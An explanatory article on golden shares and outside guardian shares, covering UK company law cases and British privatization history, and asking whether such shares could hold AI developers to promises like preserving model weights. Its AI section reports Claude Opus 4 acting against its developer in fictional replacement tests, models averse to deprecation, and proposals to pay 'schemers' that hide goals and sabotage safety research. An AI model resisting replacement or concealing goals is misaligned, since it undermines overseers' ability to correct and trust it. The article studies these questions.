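# Golden shares and special voting shares held by outside guardians

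## What a guardian share is, and which promises to AI it might protect

A guardian share is a share in a company that carries special powers. An outsider holds it to protect a purpose or a promise rather than to earn money. This guardian may be a government, a trust, a foundation or a company created for the task. When a government holds the share, people usually call it a golden share, though British official documents use "special share". These shares became well known in the 1980s, when Britain sold off state industries but wanted a say in who could buy them afterwards. News organisations, a coffee company, a search engine and the AI developer Anthropic have also used versions of them.

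### Shares, votes and the constitution

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Its owners hold shares, and an ordinary share normally gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote. Shareholders elect directors rather than running the business themselves. The directors, meeting as a board, appoint the managers and make the largest decisions.

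A company's internal rules are set out in its constitution. In the UK this is mainly the articles of association; in Delaware, where many American companies register, it is the certificate of incorporation, or charter. Shareholders can change the constitution, so a promise written there is only weakly protected. Suppose a UK company has 100 shares with one vote each, and its founders have written into the articles that it will never sell its archive. Amending the articles normally takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so a buyer who acquires 80 shares can delete the promise, replace the directors and sell the archive within a few weeks.

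Companies can also issue more than one class of share, each with its own rights. Founders of technology companies often keep a class with ten votes per share. A guardian share is usually a class with a single share in it. The founders in the earlier example could create one such share, give it to a museum trust, and provide in the articles that the company may not sell the archive without the trust's consent. This would be a class right, meaning a right attached to one class of share, and the buyer with 80 shares normally could not change it unless the trust agreed.

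### The four powers

| Power | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over reserved matters | The company may not take certain listed decisions without the guardian's consent | The owners of the search engine Ecosia cannot sell it unless the Purpose Foundation agrees |
| Ownership cap | No one may hold more than a fixed share of the company or its votes | Britain's golden share in the carmaker Jaguar kept every other holder to 15% |
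| Step-in votes | The guardian gains extra votes when a set event occurs | The holder of the Reuters Founders Share could outvote everyone else if one person reached 30% control |
| Appointment right | The guardian elects and removes some or all of the directors | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors through its own class of share |

Some guardian shares combine several of these rights. The right to appoint directors gives the most influence over ordinary business, because directors make decisions every month that no one would think to put on a list of reserved matters. A veto covers fewer decisions but is easier to enforce, because one only has to check whether the guardian signed.

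A guardian share typically has a face value of about £1, pays no dividend, and entitles its holder to only that amount if the company closes. Investors tolerate it more readily because it takes none of their profits (though they may pay less for shares in a company that no one can take over). A guardian with a large financial stake would also have the same reason as other shareholders to accept a high offer for its shares. But a guardian with nothing to gain may lack the money to go to court or the motive to keep monitoring the company.

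The guardian has to be an outsider because a majority of shareholders can remove or overrule almost anyone inside the company. They can dismiss directors, who can dismiss staff, and founders sell their shares or die. Requiring an outsider's consent protects a promise only if the people who want to break it cannot dismiss, outvote or buy off the guardian. Even then, the guardian may agree to waive the promise, which can end the protection within hours.

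### What developers have promised

A few developers and researchers now discuss promises to AI, which are commitments meant to benefit an AI system. Could a guardian share hold a company to such a promise after its managers or owners change their minds?

Most of the concrete promises to AI come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It has a team working on model welfare, which concerns the possibility that AI systems have interests that matter morally. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's public stance on this question as unusual for a technology company and said it further separated Anthropic from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

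In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it deploys "for significant internal use moving forward". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model again, but no one can once every copy is lost. The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

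Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights does not cover models it trains and then shelves, or those it uses only lightly in-house. Keeping weights is also different from running them. Anthropic called preservation a small and low-cost step, but it retires models because the cost of keeping them available to the public grows roughly in line with their number.

In the same document, Anthropic promises that when it deprecates a model (schedules it for withdrawal), it will interview the model about its development and use, record any preferences about future models, and store the transcripts with the weights. It does not commit to acting on those preferences. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its retirement were broadly neutral but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol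 and published a pilot support page.

Its reasons were partly about safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 acted against its developer's intentions when it faced replacement and had no other recourse. If a model's expectations about retirement affect how it behaves, the company has a practical interest in the model believing its promises.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) restated the promise in January 2026, with two changes. (Anthropic uses this document to train the model and describe its intended character. It is not the company's legal constitution, and Anthropic doesn't intend it to be a rigid legal document.) The restatement adds an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights, and an intention to try to preserve the weights even if Anthropic ceases to exist. The promise is therefore slightly weaker while the company exists and slightly stronger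 afterwards, though Anthropic states only an intention to try. Anthropic also listed looser undertakings to Claude, such as seeking its feedback on major decisions that might affect it and giving "appropriate weight" to its interests.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company went beyond its promises by keeping the model available to paying users and, after the model expressed an interest in sharing its musings, giving it a newsletter for at least three months. Anthropic expressly declined to commit to doing the same for every later model. In August 2026, the weights promise was still on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the page where developers look up retirement dates.

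A newer rule applies to Anthropic's customers. From 12 November 2026, the company's usage policy forbids sustained and gratuitous abuse of its models, according to *禁止虐待Claude* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Because Anthropic wrote the rule, it can also delete it.

*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to deprecation itself. If that is right, a guardian who enforces the promise to store their weights would be protecting less than the models want. Starlight also reports that newer models show much less of this aversion. The evidence is hard to interpret because a model's statements about itself depend on its training and on how someone asks.

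### Proposals to pay AI systems

Other promises exist only as proposals, and they involve larger sums. *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research, June 2025), sets out the best-known one. A schemer is an AI that hides goals its developers would reject. The proposal concerns a schemer too weak to seize power itself but able to help against more dangerous successors. The developer would offer to donate money to a foundation, earmarked for that AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes it knows about. Most of the money would probably sit in escrow for years, until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

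That August, Lukas Finnveden suggested more broadly, in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, that developers should promise to compensate AIs for harm they suffer as a result of helping humans, particularly where the humans had deceived them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this into sample text for a developer to adopt. The imaginary company in the draft "intends" to compensate AIs if it can do so without significantly harming its other interests, but says it cannot yet make firm commitments. It does promise to save the weights of deployed systems, unless the models ask otherwise, so that they can still be compensated later.

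All of this depends on whether the AI believes the offer. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, show why with a trading game. If a buyer and a seller both perform, each gets 3 units of value. If the seller delivers and the buyer doesn't pay, the buyer gets 5 and the seller 0. If neither performs, each keeps 1. Without a court, the buyer does better by not paying whatever the seller does, and the seller does better by not delivering, so they don't trade and each keeps 1. An enforceable contract cuts the cheating buyer's payoff from 5 to 2, so the buyer does better by paying and getting 3.

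An AI that reveals its own misalignment is like a seller who delivers before being paid. It can't take the information back, and the developer can then retrain the model and keep the money. A developer can offer more to make up for the AI's doubt that it will be paid, but Stastny and his co-authors point out that an implausibly high offer may look like a trick.

### Why the AI cannot enforce a promise itself

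The most obvious obstacle is that no AI system is a legal person, so it cannot own the money, sign the contract or bring the claim. Salib and Goldstein describe AI systems as the property of the companies that make them, and agreements between humans and AIs as "unenforceable at best" under current law. They would change this by giving sufficiently capable AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. Even that might not be enough. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* points out that an AI might not trust human courts to rule against humans "when push comes to shove".

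A person who wants to help the model is not much better placed than the model to enforce a company's promise to it. A public announcement is generally not a contract if nobody gave anything in return for it, so there may be no one with standing to complain if the company breaks its promise.

The developer making the promise also controls the AI receiving it. The developer owns or rents the computers, chooses the training data, and decides what the model sees and whether it runs. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, so an AI that receives a generous offer has good reason to suspect a test. By default, it will not remember the negotiation afterwards. A guardian share cannot solve this problem, because the AI would also have to believe that the guardian is real. It might help a little, because company constitutions are public filings, and a real guardian with a history would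 leave documents that are harder to fake than a line in a prompt.

Finally, the company may be sold or change its views. The people who wrote Anthropic's promises evidently take model welfare seriously, but a future owner may think the idea mistaken or even dangerous. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, holds in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs are not conscious and have no feelings, and that training them to expect rights will make them harder to control. An owner who agreed with him could drop every promise described above in good conscience. The phrase "lifetime of Anthropic as a company" is also a problem, because a merger can end a company's legal existence while its business and stored weights continue under another owner.

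A guardian share might help protect some promises to AI, such as promises about what happens to an AI's weights. Stastny and his co-authors propose a foundation that would let an AI put its trust in trustees rather than in the developer, but a foundation that only holds money has no say over the weights. A guardian share would give it one. For other promises, the share would be unnecessary. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals with quick, irreversible payouts that the AI can verify, and these need no further protection once the developer has paid.

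The promise to preserve model weights looks like the best candidate. Deleting a model is an identifiable act that a veto could cover, and keeping the promise costs the company little. Deferred payment is harder to protect because a veto is no use once the company has run out of money, so the money would have to leave the company early. A veto also cannot make the company carry out a retirement interview. A guardian would struggle to say when the company had failed to give "appropriate weight" to a model's interests.

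## How UK company law protects a special share from other shareholders

UK law protects a guardian's veto by requiring both the shareholders as a whole and the class concerned to approve any change to the rights of a class of shares. If the class consists of a single £1 share, its holder alone decides whether the class approves. The other shareholders cannot override a refusal, whether they hold 75% of the company's votes or 99%.

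This protects only the rights attached to the share, though, and a majority can often make a right worthless without changing its wording. Much of the drafting of a special share is meant to prevent that.

### Majorities and entrenched provisions

A company can change its articles by special resolution, which requires a 75% vote, as the law firm Harper James explains. Section 21 of the Companies Act 2006 gives companies this power and, according to the accountancy body ACCA, restates an older rule.

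Companies used to have trouble restricting the power to change their articles. In *Restraining the Exercise of Corporate Statutory Powers*, Jaffey describes an 1879 case in which a company's articles declared one provision unalterable. The judge rejected this restriction in a five-line judgment. In a 1905 case, another company required a four-fifths majority for any change, but the court held that three-quarters was still enough.

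Section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006* now lets a company's articles set stricter conditions for changing specified provisions than those for a special resolution, which those judges had refused to allow. A company could require 90% of the votes, for example, or an outsider's consent. *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, by the law firm Myerson, gives an outsider's consent as a typical case. The members can still change an entrenched provision if they all agree, and so can a court with power to alter the articles.

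The exception for unanimous agreement is a good reason to give the guardian a share. In the earlier example, the company's articles forbid it to sell its archive without a museum trust's consent. If the trust owns no shares, a buyer who acquires all 100 becomes the only member and can delete the provision, because its agreement alone is unanimous. If the trust holds even one share, unanimity requires the trust's agreement too.

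Myerson also describes a rule that a company can entrench a provision only when it is formed or with every member's agreement. That rule is in section 22(2), the only part of section 22 that the government has not brought into force. A cautious company might get unanimous agreement anyway.

### A class of one

Entrenchment can protect any article, whereas section 630 of the *Companies Act 2006* protects the rights attached to a class of shares. These rights typically concern votes, dividends and the return of capital, according to the Act's official notes. Unless the articles set a different procedure, varying them requires written consent from the holders of three-quarters of the class by face value, or a special resolution at a separate meeting of the class. If the class has only one holder, that holder must consent, as Jaffey notes of the same rule in the previous Act.

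Under section 630, rewriting the article that explains how the guardian's veto can be changed also counts as varying the veto, even if the veto itself is left alone. Abolishing the veto counts as varying it too, so the majority cannot use either change to avoid the rules on variation.

Badly written articles are the greater danger. If the articles contain their own procedure for varying class rights, that procedure applies, even if it is weaker than the one in the Act. For example, if they let 75% of all shareholders vary the rights of any class, the guardian could only ask a court, within 21 days, to cancel the change as unfairly prejudicial, which is much weaker protection than a veto.

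In the Court of Appeal case *DnaNudge v Ventura Capital* (2023), the company's articles gave other shareholders a way around the protection for preferred shares. The investment firm Ventura had paid about £40 million for preferred shares in DnaNudge, a health technology company. These shares had first claim on the proceeds if the company was sold or wound up, and no one could vary or abolish their rights without consent from the holders of more than 75% of them. But another article allowed a majority of all shareholders to convert the preferred shares into ordinary ones, and the ordinary shareholders held about 87% of the total. In 2022, when the company was running short of cash, they converted the preferred shares.

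The court ruled the conversion void. Everyone accepted that cutting the preferred shares' annual return from 8% to 7% would have needed the class's consent, and the judges thought it made no sense that abolishing the return altogether would not. Ventura won, but it took sixteen months and two courts to correct what the judges regarded as a drafting mistake.

The Court of Appeal distinguished older cases in which companies had cancelled preference shares and repaid their holders on the terms those shares carried. Those cancellations gave effect to the holders' rights, so they needed no class consent. A guardian should therefore refuse any article that lets the company redeem the special share for £1 when it chooses, because the company could say that it was only carrying out the share's terms.

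### Rights given to a named holder

Sometimes the articles give special powers to a named person rather than to a particular share. *Cumbrian Newspapers Group Ltd v Cumberland & Westmorland Herald Newspaper & Printing* (1986), reported by ICLR, is the leading case on whether these powers are class rights. It began with a deal between two local newspaper companies in the north of England.

In 1968 Cumbrian Newspapers gave up a competing paper and took 10.67% of the shares in the company that published the Herald. The Herald company changed its articles of association to make it difficult for an outsider to gain control of its papers. The new articles gave Cumbrian Newspapers, by name, first refusal over shares that other holders wanted to sell, rights over any new shares, and the right to appoint a director as long as it kept at least 10% of the shares. Years later the Herald's directors wanted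 to cancel these rights by special resolution. Cumbrian Newspapers could not have blocked the resolution alone, because that takes more than 25% of the votes.

Its shares were ordinary shares like everyone else's, so it was not obvious that it belonged to any separate class. Mr Justice Scott distinguished three kinds of right that articles might contain:

- **Rights attached to particular shares**, such as a preference share's right to a fixed dividend. These are class rights.
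- **Rights given to someone in another capacity.** In an old case called Eley, a company's articles named a man as its solicitor. Holding shares had nothing to do with that job, so his right to it was not a class right.
- **Rights given to someone as a member of the company, but not attached to particular shares.** Scott put Cumbrian Newspapers' rights here, and held that they were class rights too.

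Scott's reason was partly practical. If the Act protected only rights attached to particular shares, a 75% majority could cancel a bargain like this one at any time, and he thought it would be surprising if Parliament had intended that. The Herald company therefore needed Cumbrian Newspapers' consent.

Network Rail (2019), the company that runs most of Britain's railway track, has a similar arrangement in its articles. A "Special Member", who is the Secretary of State or a nominated successor, appoints a "Special Director". Network Rail has no share capital, so these powers cannot be attached to a share. Section 631 gives classes of members in such companies almost the same protection as section 630 gives classes of shares.

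The Eley category shows why the drafting of a promise to AI matters. If the articles only state that the company will keep its models' weights, no member has a special right, and members can delete the statement with 75% of the votes. The articles need to give the guardian, as a member, a right to refuse consent.

### When the right survives but loses its value

Greenhalgh v Arderne Cinemas (1946) shows that a class right may give little protection. The company had ten-shilling shares and two-shilling shares, each with one vote. Greenhalgh's two-shilling shares gave him a strong voting position until the company split every ten-shilling share into five two-shilling shares, each with one vote. As a hypothetical example, if he had 150 votes against 100 before the split, he would have had 150 against 500 after it.

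The Court of Appeal accepted that Greenhalgh had lost control as a business matter, but held that no one had varied his legal rights, because he still had one vote per share. A few years later, in White v Bristol Aeroplane, the court took the same approach to a planned issue of bonus shares (new shares given to existing holders without charge) that would reduce the preference shareholders' proportion of the votes. Jaffey reads such cases as holding that courts will not imply a class right to keep one's existing proportion of the votes, so a class that wants this protection needs it written into the articles.

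The same reasoning applies to a guardian share. If its holder can veto the sale of "the company's archive", the company could move the archive into a subsidiary and sell the subsidiary without changing the wording of the veto.

Drafters list acts that the articles treat as a variation of the special share's rights, even if a court would not. A simple clause might read: "Each of the following is deemed to vary the rights of the Special Share and has effect only with its holder's written consent." The list could include amending certain articles, issuing new voting shares, selling a large part of the business and winding the company up. The British state used this technique in its special shares.

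Articles can also state that an action does not vary class rights. DnaNudge's articles said this about creating a new class of shares with better rights than the existing ones. A guardian whose company's articles list actions that are deemed to vary its rights should check that no other article excludes any of them.

### Extra votes and side agreements

A special share can also carry enough votes to defeat a particular resolution. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed this in Bushell v Faith (1969). A brother owned 100 of a company's 300 shares, and his two sisters owned the rest. The articles tripled a director's votes on any resolution to remove that director, so when the sisters tried to remove him, he had 300 votes to their 200.

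The Companies Act then in force let a simple majority remove a director, whatever the articles provided. Lord Morris, dissenting, thought the tripled votes made a mockery of the Act. The other judges answered that Parliament had fixed the majority needed but left companies free to decide how many votes each share carried. Two judges in the case suggested, in remarks that were not part of the decision, that extra votes could validly defeat a change to the articles.

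If the other shareholders have 99 votes, a guardian needs 34 to stop a special resolution, because 99 out of 133 is just under the required 75%. With 33 votes the guardian would lose. But a fixed number of votes can be diluted, as happened to Greenhalgh. If the company issues another 100 ordinary shares, 34 votes are not nearly enough. It is safer to give the share as many votes as it takes to defeat the resolution.

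A contract outside the articles gives weaker protection. In Russell v Northern Bank, four executives and a bank owned a brick company in Northern Ireland. They agreed with one another, and with the company, that it would create no new shares unless all of them consented in writing. In 1988 the board proposed to create almost four million new shares. The House of Lords held in 1992 that the company's promise was unenforceable, because a company cannot contract out of powers that statute gives it. The court upheld the shareholders' promises to each other about how they would vote.

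Section 22 now allows a company's articles to restrict how they can be changed, but it does not cover a separate contract in which the company promises never to change them. An agreement among shareholders also binds only the people who sign it, so a founder who promises a trust never to vote for deleting a model's weights can sell their shares to someone who has not made that promise.

Keystone Law's *Do golden shares really protect control?* (2026) suggests that golden shares can be more symbolic than real, and that sophisticated investors now prefer shareholder agreements, weighted votes or reserved matters. Part of its case rests on European rulings against governments, which don't settle what a private guardian can do under section 630. A special share can carry both weighted votes and reserved matters, so these are not really alternatives to it. Shareholder agreements are a separate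 tool, but they are the most likely of the three to fail when a new owner arrives.

### An attempt to delete an ownership cap

Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares, and its articles forbid anyone to hold more than 15. Five investors hold 13 shares each and a sixth holds 15, for a total of 80. A bidder offers a good price for the whole company, but can buy it only if the cap is removed.

Without a special share, the six investors can pass a special resolution with their 80% of the votes. The other shareholders could complain that the majority had not acted in good faith for the benefit of the company, as judges require when articles are changed, but the complaint would probably fail. In a later round of the Greenhalgh dispute, the Court of Appeal allowed the majority to change the articles so that its leader could sell control to an outsider. An entrenched provision requiring 90% would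 help more, because the six would then need half of the remaining 20 shares.

A £1 special share held by a trust changes this result if the articles treat any change to the cap as a variation of that share's rights. The six investors would still win their vote, but they would also need the trust's written consent to change the cap. Persuading the other 20 shareholders or issuing a thousand new ordinary shares would not overcome a refusal by the trust, because none of those shares would belong to the trust's class.

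The deeming article matters even here, because the cap is a general rule about ordinary shares. Without that article, the investors could argue that deleting the cap did not change any of the trust's rights, and after Greenhalgh they might well win.

They could also leave the cap alone and have the board sell the entire business to a new company that has no cap. The old company would pay the money out to its shareholders, the bidder would end up with the business, and the trust would be left with a veto over an empty company. Only an article that covers disposals would apply to this, and it would have to include sales by subsidiaries and a series of small sales that add up to a large one. The trust would also need to find out in time to seek an injunction before the sale goes through, because section 40 of the Act generally protects a buyer who deals with a company in good faith, even if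 the directors exceeded their powers under the constitution.

The investors' last resort is to seek a scheme of arrangement, a court-approved reorganisation that can bind shareholders who voted against it. Section 632 preserves the courts' power to approve one. In the Privy Council case *Cable & Wireless Jamaica Ltd v Eric Jason Abrahams*, a Jamaican company had tried to use a scheme to cancel its minority's shares. Holders of 98.48% of the shares voted, by value, supported it. The law firm ALN (2025) reads the ruling as confirming that schemes cannot override statutory safeguards for minority shareholders. That should encourage a guardian, although the case concerned Jamaican law and did not involve a special share.

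A company in financial difficulty can also ask a court to impose a restructuring plan on a class that has rejected it. One condition is that the class would be no worse off under the plan than if the plan failed. The trust's share is worth £1 and pays no dividend, so the trust would have almost no money to lose and its objection might carry little weight.

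## British privatization golden shares: Britoil, Jaguar and the electricity companies

In the 1980s and 1990s, British ministers kept golden shares in more than forty companies they were selling to private investors. Like the trust's £1 share in the last example, most of these shares gave their holder a veto over removing a 15% ownership cap. Ministers used this power very differently from company to company and eventually gave it up in most cases.

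### The standard terms

Ministers wanted a say over who bought these companies for different reasons. Jaguar's golden share was meant to protect the carmaker from unwelcome bids "in its formative years as an independent company", according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. With defence companies, ministers were concerned about national security.

Hansard (1987) lists twelve companies with golden shares, most of them in oil, defence, telecommunications or transport. Hansard (1996) lists nineteen, eight of which were also on the 1987 list. Most of the other eleven were electricity businesses. Golden shares in twelve regional electricity companies and ten water companies were created after the first list and had ended before the second.

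In December 1996 a Treasury minister summarised the usual powers, in an answer printed in Hansard (1996):

1. The government could redeem the share at any time for its face value, usually £1.
2. No person, or group acting together, could hold more than 15% of the company. If someone did, the directors could cancel the votes on the excess.
3. Changing any of these three clauses required both a shareholders' resolution and the government's written consent.

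Because its directors could cancel votes, a company could enforce the cap itself. Someone who built up a 20% stake would still have only the votes of a 15% stake. But the redemption clause let a minister end the protection without the agreement of the company, its shareholders or Parliament.

Some golden shares carried extra terms, mainly for defence, covering the nationality of chief executives and other directors, sales of important assets, and how much of the company foreigners could own in total. The government normally had no vote at shareholders' meetings and could speak only about its own rights.

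Only some of the golden shares had an end date. A table in Hansard (1995) gives 31 March 1995 for all twelve regional electricity companies, but no date for British Aerospace, Rolls-Royce or British Gas. Nicholas Ridley, the trade secretary, said that "timeless" shares protected national security, while time-limited ones protected a company recovering from state ownership until it could compete (Hansard, 1989). The shares in the power generators National Power and PowerGen did not fit this distinction. They had no end date, but a minister later defended them on grounds of competition.

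### Britoil: a promise of independence becomes a bargain

Britoil was a Glasgow-based North Sea oil company formed from the state oil corporation. Nigel Lawson set up its golden share in 1982, when he was energy secretary. He told Parliament that the powers would be a "most formidable deterrent" to any attempt to take control by someone the government considered unacceptable. The next day a fellow minister, Hamish Gray, made a broader promise of "effective safeguards for Britoil's independence". Opposition MPs read both statements back to Lawson six years later (Hansard, 1988).

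According to Hansard (1988), article 71C let the holder of Britoil's golden share, the government, call a meeting and outvote all the other shareholders on any resolution if someone made a formal offer for more than half of the shares or gained control of that many. The share did not stop anyone from buying the company, but the government could use its votes to choose the directors. Another article put the directors in sole charge of the business, so the government could keep a majority owner from running it.

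BP tested the government's golden share in Britoil in the winter of 1987–88. On 18 December the Treasury announced that "in present circumstances" it intended to use the share to prevent any bidder from gaining control of the board. BP kept buying Britoil shares. By 1 February the American company Arco had agreed to sell BP its 24% stake, which took BP to nearly 54%. Three weeks later BP owned about 80%.

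Lawson, by now chancellor, chose to negotiate with BP, although he could have left it owning most of a company it did not control. He argued that the 1982 promise had only ever concerned "unacceptable" owners, and that whether BP was acceptable would depend on what it offered. He announced the terms on 23 February (Hansard, 1988). BP would raise the two companies' combined exploration spending from about £200 million in 1988 to between £300 million and £325 million by 1990. It would run its British, Norwegian and Irish fields from Glasgow, move 50 to 75 senior people to Scotland, and not let total staff numbers in Aberdeen and Glasgow fall "as a result of the acquisition". The government would have a say in choosing the chairman and most of the non-executive directors.

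In return, the government said it did not intend to use the share as long as BP kept its word. If it did not, Lawson said, the government could remove the entire board and appoint another. That would be a drastic remedy for a minor breach, such as a missed research grant. Some of BP's commitments were also loosely worded. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell pointed out that BP only "expects" to spend more on research at Scottish universities, and asked why it could not promise to.

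The jobs assurance was tested in 1989, when BP announced 970 redundancies in Aberdeen and Glasgow. BP said it still employed more people there than the two companies had before the takeover. McGregor reported in The Herald, a Glasgow newspaper, that the House of Commons energy committee concluded BP had kept to the letter of the assurance, but was not convinced it had acted "fully in accord with the spirit". The committee also thought it debatable whether BP's sale of $610 million of Britoil's assets counted as ordinary trading. It recommended keeping the golden share for the time being.

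The government redeemed the share anyway in July 1990. In Hansard (1990), the energy minister Peter Morrison reported that estimates of the reserves in Britoil's producing fields had risen by 24.5%, against a promised 5%. He also said that BP was confident of spending £310 million on exploration that year and that Scotland had about 500 more jobs. Labour's Frank Dobson objected that BP was counting wells on acreage it had since sold. Morrison conceded that others would operate some of the wells but said all would be drilled. BP's assurances on exploration ran only "up to 1990", and he thought the company should now be as free as any other.

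The share therefore secured Scotland about two and a half years of supervised promises from BP. It is hard to tell how much BP would have done without them, since exploration was recovering everywhere after the oil price collapse of 1986. Lawson also credited the share with keeping foreign buyers away, which is plausible. But Britoil lost its independence, which Gray had promised to safeguard.

The government could also deal with an unwelcome shareholder without a golden share. It had none in BP, where the Kuwait Investment Office had built up a large stake, but in 1988 ministers accepted the competition authority's recommendation that the Kuwaitis cut their holding to 9.9%, according to Hansard (1988). Unlike a private trust, a state that gives up its golden share can still use its powers under merger law.

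### Jaguar: fourteen months early

Jaguar's cap on shareholdings was simpler and formally stronger. From the company's sale in August 1984 until 31 December 1990, nobody could hold more than 15% of its shares unless both the shareholders and the government agreed.

By the autumn of 1989 Jaguar had reported its first half-year loss since privatization, and its sales in America had been falling for two years. Ford had announced in September that it wanted a stake. Jaguar's chairman, John Egan, preferred to stay independent and was negotiating to sell a minority holding to General Motors.

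On the afternoon of 31 October Ridley told Parliament that he would consent to removing the cap if 75% of the votes cast by shareholders supported it. He said nobody had asked him to do so. Egan had heard the news at 11.45 that morning, according to Hansard's *Jaguar plc*. Two days later Jaguar's board recommended a $2.5 billion offer from Ford, at more than double the share price before Ford showed interest, and General Motors withdrew. The Los Angeles Times' *Jaguar Shifts Gears, Backs Buyout by Ford* quotes Egan's explanation: "Independence is one matter; the shareholders' requirements is another matter."

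Lifting the cap also required the shareholders' approval, and at that price they were unlikely to refuse. They voted 99.4% in favour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaguar Shareholders OK Takeover* (1989). Correspondence with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, shows that Ford had control by 10 December.

Ridley's reasons, in Hansard (1989), were that speculation about what he might do was distorting everyone's decisions, and that the cap would expire in fourteen months anyway. Labour's Bryan Gould asked why he had not first used the share to get guarantees from the bidders about jobs and factories. Ridley read out a letter from September in which Gould had wondered whether it might be better to settle the matter quickly. He also answered that the golden share had never given the government control over where Jaguar put its plants or its research, and that it would have been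 wrong to use it that way.

That described the articles correctly, but it is a poor reason for not bargaining. A guardian whose consent a buyer needs can ask for things that its veto does not cover. In January 1988 Lawson told MPs that the location of Britoil's headquarters was a matter for its board, but six weeks later he had BP's promise to run its North Sea business from Glasgow. Ridley's better argument was that the share had an expiry date, so a bidder who found his terms too demanding could wait.

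That December he said he disliked golden shares because they could force him to make a choice that looked biased, and that he disliked them more now that Labour was thinking of using them. When an MP asked what assurances he had received from Ford before waiving the share, he said he had received none. Ford did give guarantees to Jaguar's board and said it expected to keep production in the West Midlands, but the government was not a party to any of this.

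During the October debate Dave Nellist, a Labour MP from Coventry, had asked why the minister did not give the share to Jaguar's workers if he no longer wanted it. Ridley did not take up the idea. Redeeming the share ended the veto, whereas transferring it would have given the veto to people with their own reasons to use it.

### The electricity companies: a cap with a known end date

In December 1990 the government floated the twelve regional companies that distributed and supplied electricity in England and Wales. Each had a 15% cap on individual shareholdings, backed by a golden share, and it was public knowledge that the government would redeem those golden shares on 31 March 1995.

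The conglomerate Trafalgar House launched an offer for Northern Electric in December 1994, timed so that it could take control once the golden share had expired. The bid lapsed on 10 March 1995. Three days earlier, the electricity regulator had announced that he might tighten price controls, which sent shares across the sector down by about 16%.

*Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study by the economics consultancy Oxera, traces what happened to each of the twelve electricity companies after their golden shares were redeemed. Southern Company, an American utility, announced the first successful takeover in July 1995. Within two years of redemption, eleven of the twelve had been through a takeover or merger, and seven of the eleven buyers were American. The government blocked a bid for the twelfth, Southern Electric, on competition grounds.

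The European Commission paid for Oxera's study while challenging golden shares in court, so the study's commentary deserves some caution. But the takeover dates are undisputed, and they are good evidence that the cap had been holding buyers back. Oxera found that share prices did not move unusually on the day of redemption, as one would expect when investors have known the date for years.

Nine of the ten water companies lost their golden shares on 1 January 1995, and the first bid came two months later. By the end of 2000, buyers had taken over only four. Removing the cap exposed the companies to takeover but did not ensure that anyone would want to buy them. Analysts at the time pointed out that, compared with the electricity companies, they had weaker cash flows, large investment bills and a stricter regulator.

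Oxera also argues that the caps cost shareholders money, because takeover bids came at large premiums that nobody could offer while the caps lasted. Its evidence that golden shares make companies perform worse is much weaker. In a comparison of six European companies that had such shares, four tended to do worse than similar firms and two did better.

Defenders of the policy rejected the charge that the shares had failed, arguing that the electricity shares had worked as intended because they were always meant to expire. The government had announced the end date at privatization, and the minister Jonathan Evans said in Hansard (1995) that the shares were meant to give the companies "time to establish a track record in the marketplace".

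Each electricity company also needed a licence, which outlasted its golden share and whose conditions applied whoever owned the company. When Trafalgar House gave the government assurances about its plans for Northern Electric, the regulator began turning them into amendments to the company's licence, which he would then enforce. BP's assurances about Britoil, by contrast, had rested on a letter and on a golden share that the government was free to redeem.

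The defenders' reply is convincing for the electricity companies but less so for Jaguar and Britoil. Jaguar lost its golden share more than a year before the published expiry date, just when the share had become useful, and Britoil's had no expiry date. A temporary share also suits only a temporary purpose. If one protected a promise like Anthropic's to keep its models' weights, a future owner could wait for the share to expire and then delete them.

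### Blocking by doing nothing

A year after the electricity caps expired, the government used a golden share to stop a deal. In April 1996 Southern Company said it was considering a transaction with National Power, the larger of two generating companies whose 15% caps had no end date. On 2 May the trade secretary, Ian Lang, announced he would keep both golden shares. Southern Company acknowledged in *Release issued regarding National Power* (1996) that this blocked its plan.

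Lang's reason was that the two generators' market was not yet fully competitive, and he would consider redeeming the shares once it was. The Independent's *Lang's hold on golden shares stuns generators* valued the lost bid at more than £8 billion and reported that analysts could not follow his reasoning. National Power's shares fell 32p to 527p.

Lang only had to withhold his consent, without winning a vote or going to court. This is the main advantage of a share with no end date. The government could not have done the same for a regional electricity company a year after March 1995, because it no longer had a golden share to use.

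Within nine years, Conservative governments had bargained over one golden share, waived another without asking for anything, let twelve expire and used one to block a takeover. In 1998, the year after Labour took office, The Herald's *Power company generates more takeover talk* reported that some observers thought conditions for power takeovers had eased, although the government still held its share in National Power. To predict whether a golden share would stop a bid, a buyer had to consider the minister at least as carefully as the company's articles.

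In July 1999 the European Commission's objections to golden shares, including the one in the airports company BAA, prompted the Treasury to count those it still held, and it found fourteen. The Independent's *Outlook* (1999) reported that officials at first had trouble remembering how many there were.

### Golden shares Britain holds today

The longest-lasting shares are in defence. Rolls-Royce's articles of association still include a chapter on its special share (Rolls-Royce, 2022), and BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, also has a special share. In 1989 Ridley raised the limits on total foreign ownership of both companies after reaching agreement with the European Commission (Hansard, 1989), and by 1999 the limit was 29.5%. That overall limit no longer applies, but a 15% limit on any single foreign holder remains.

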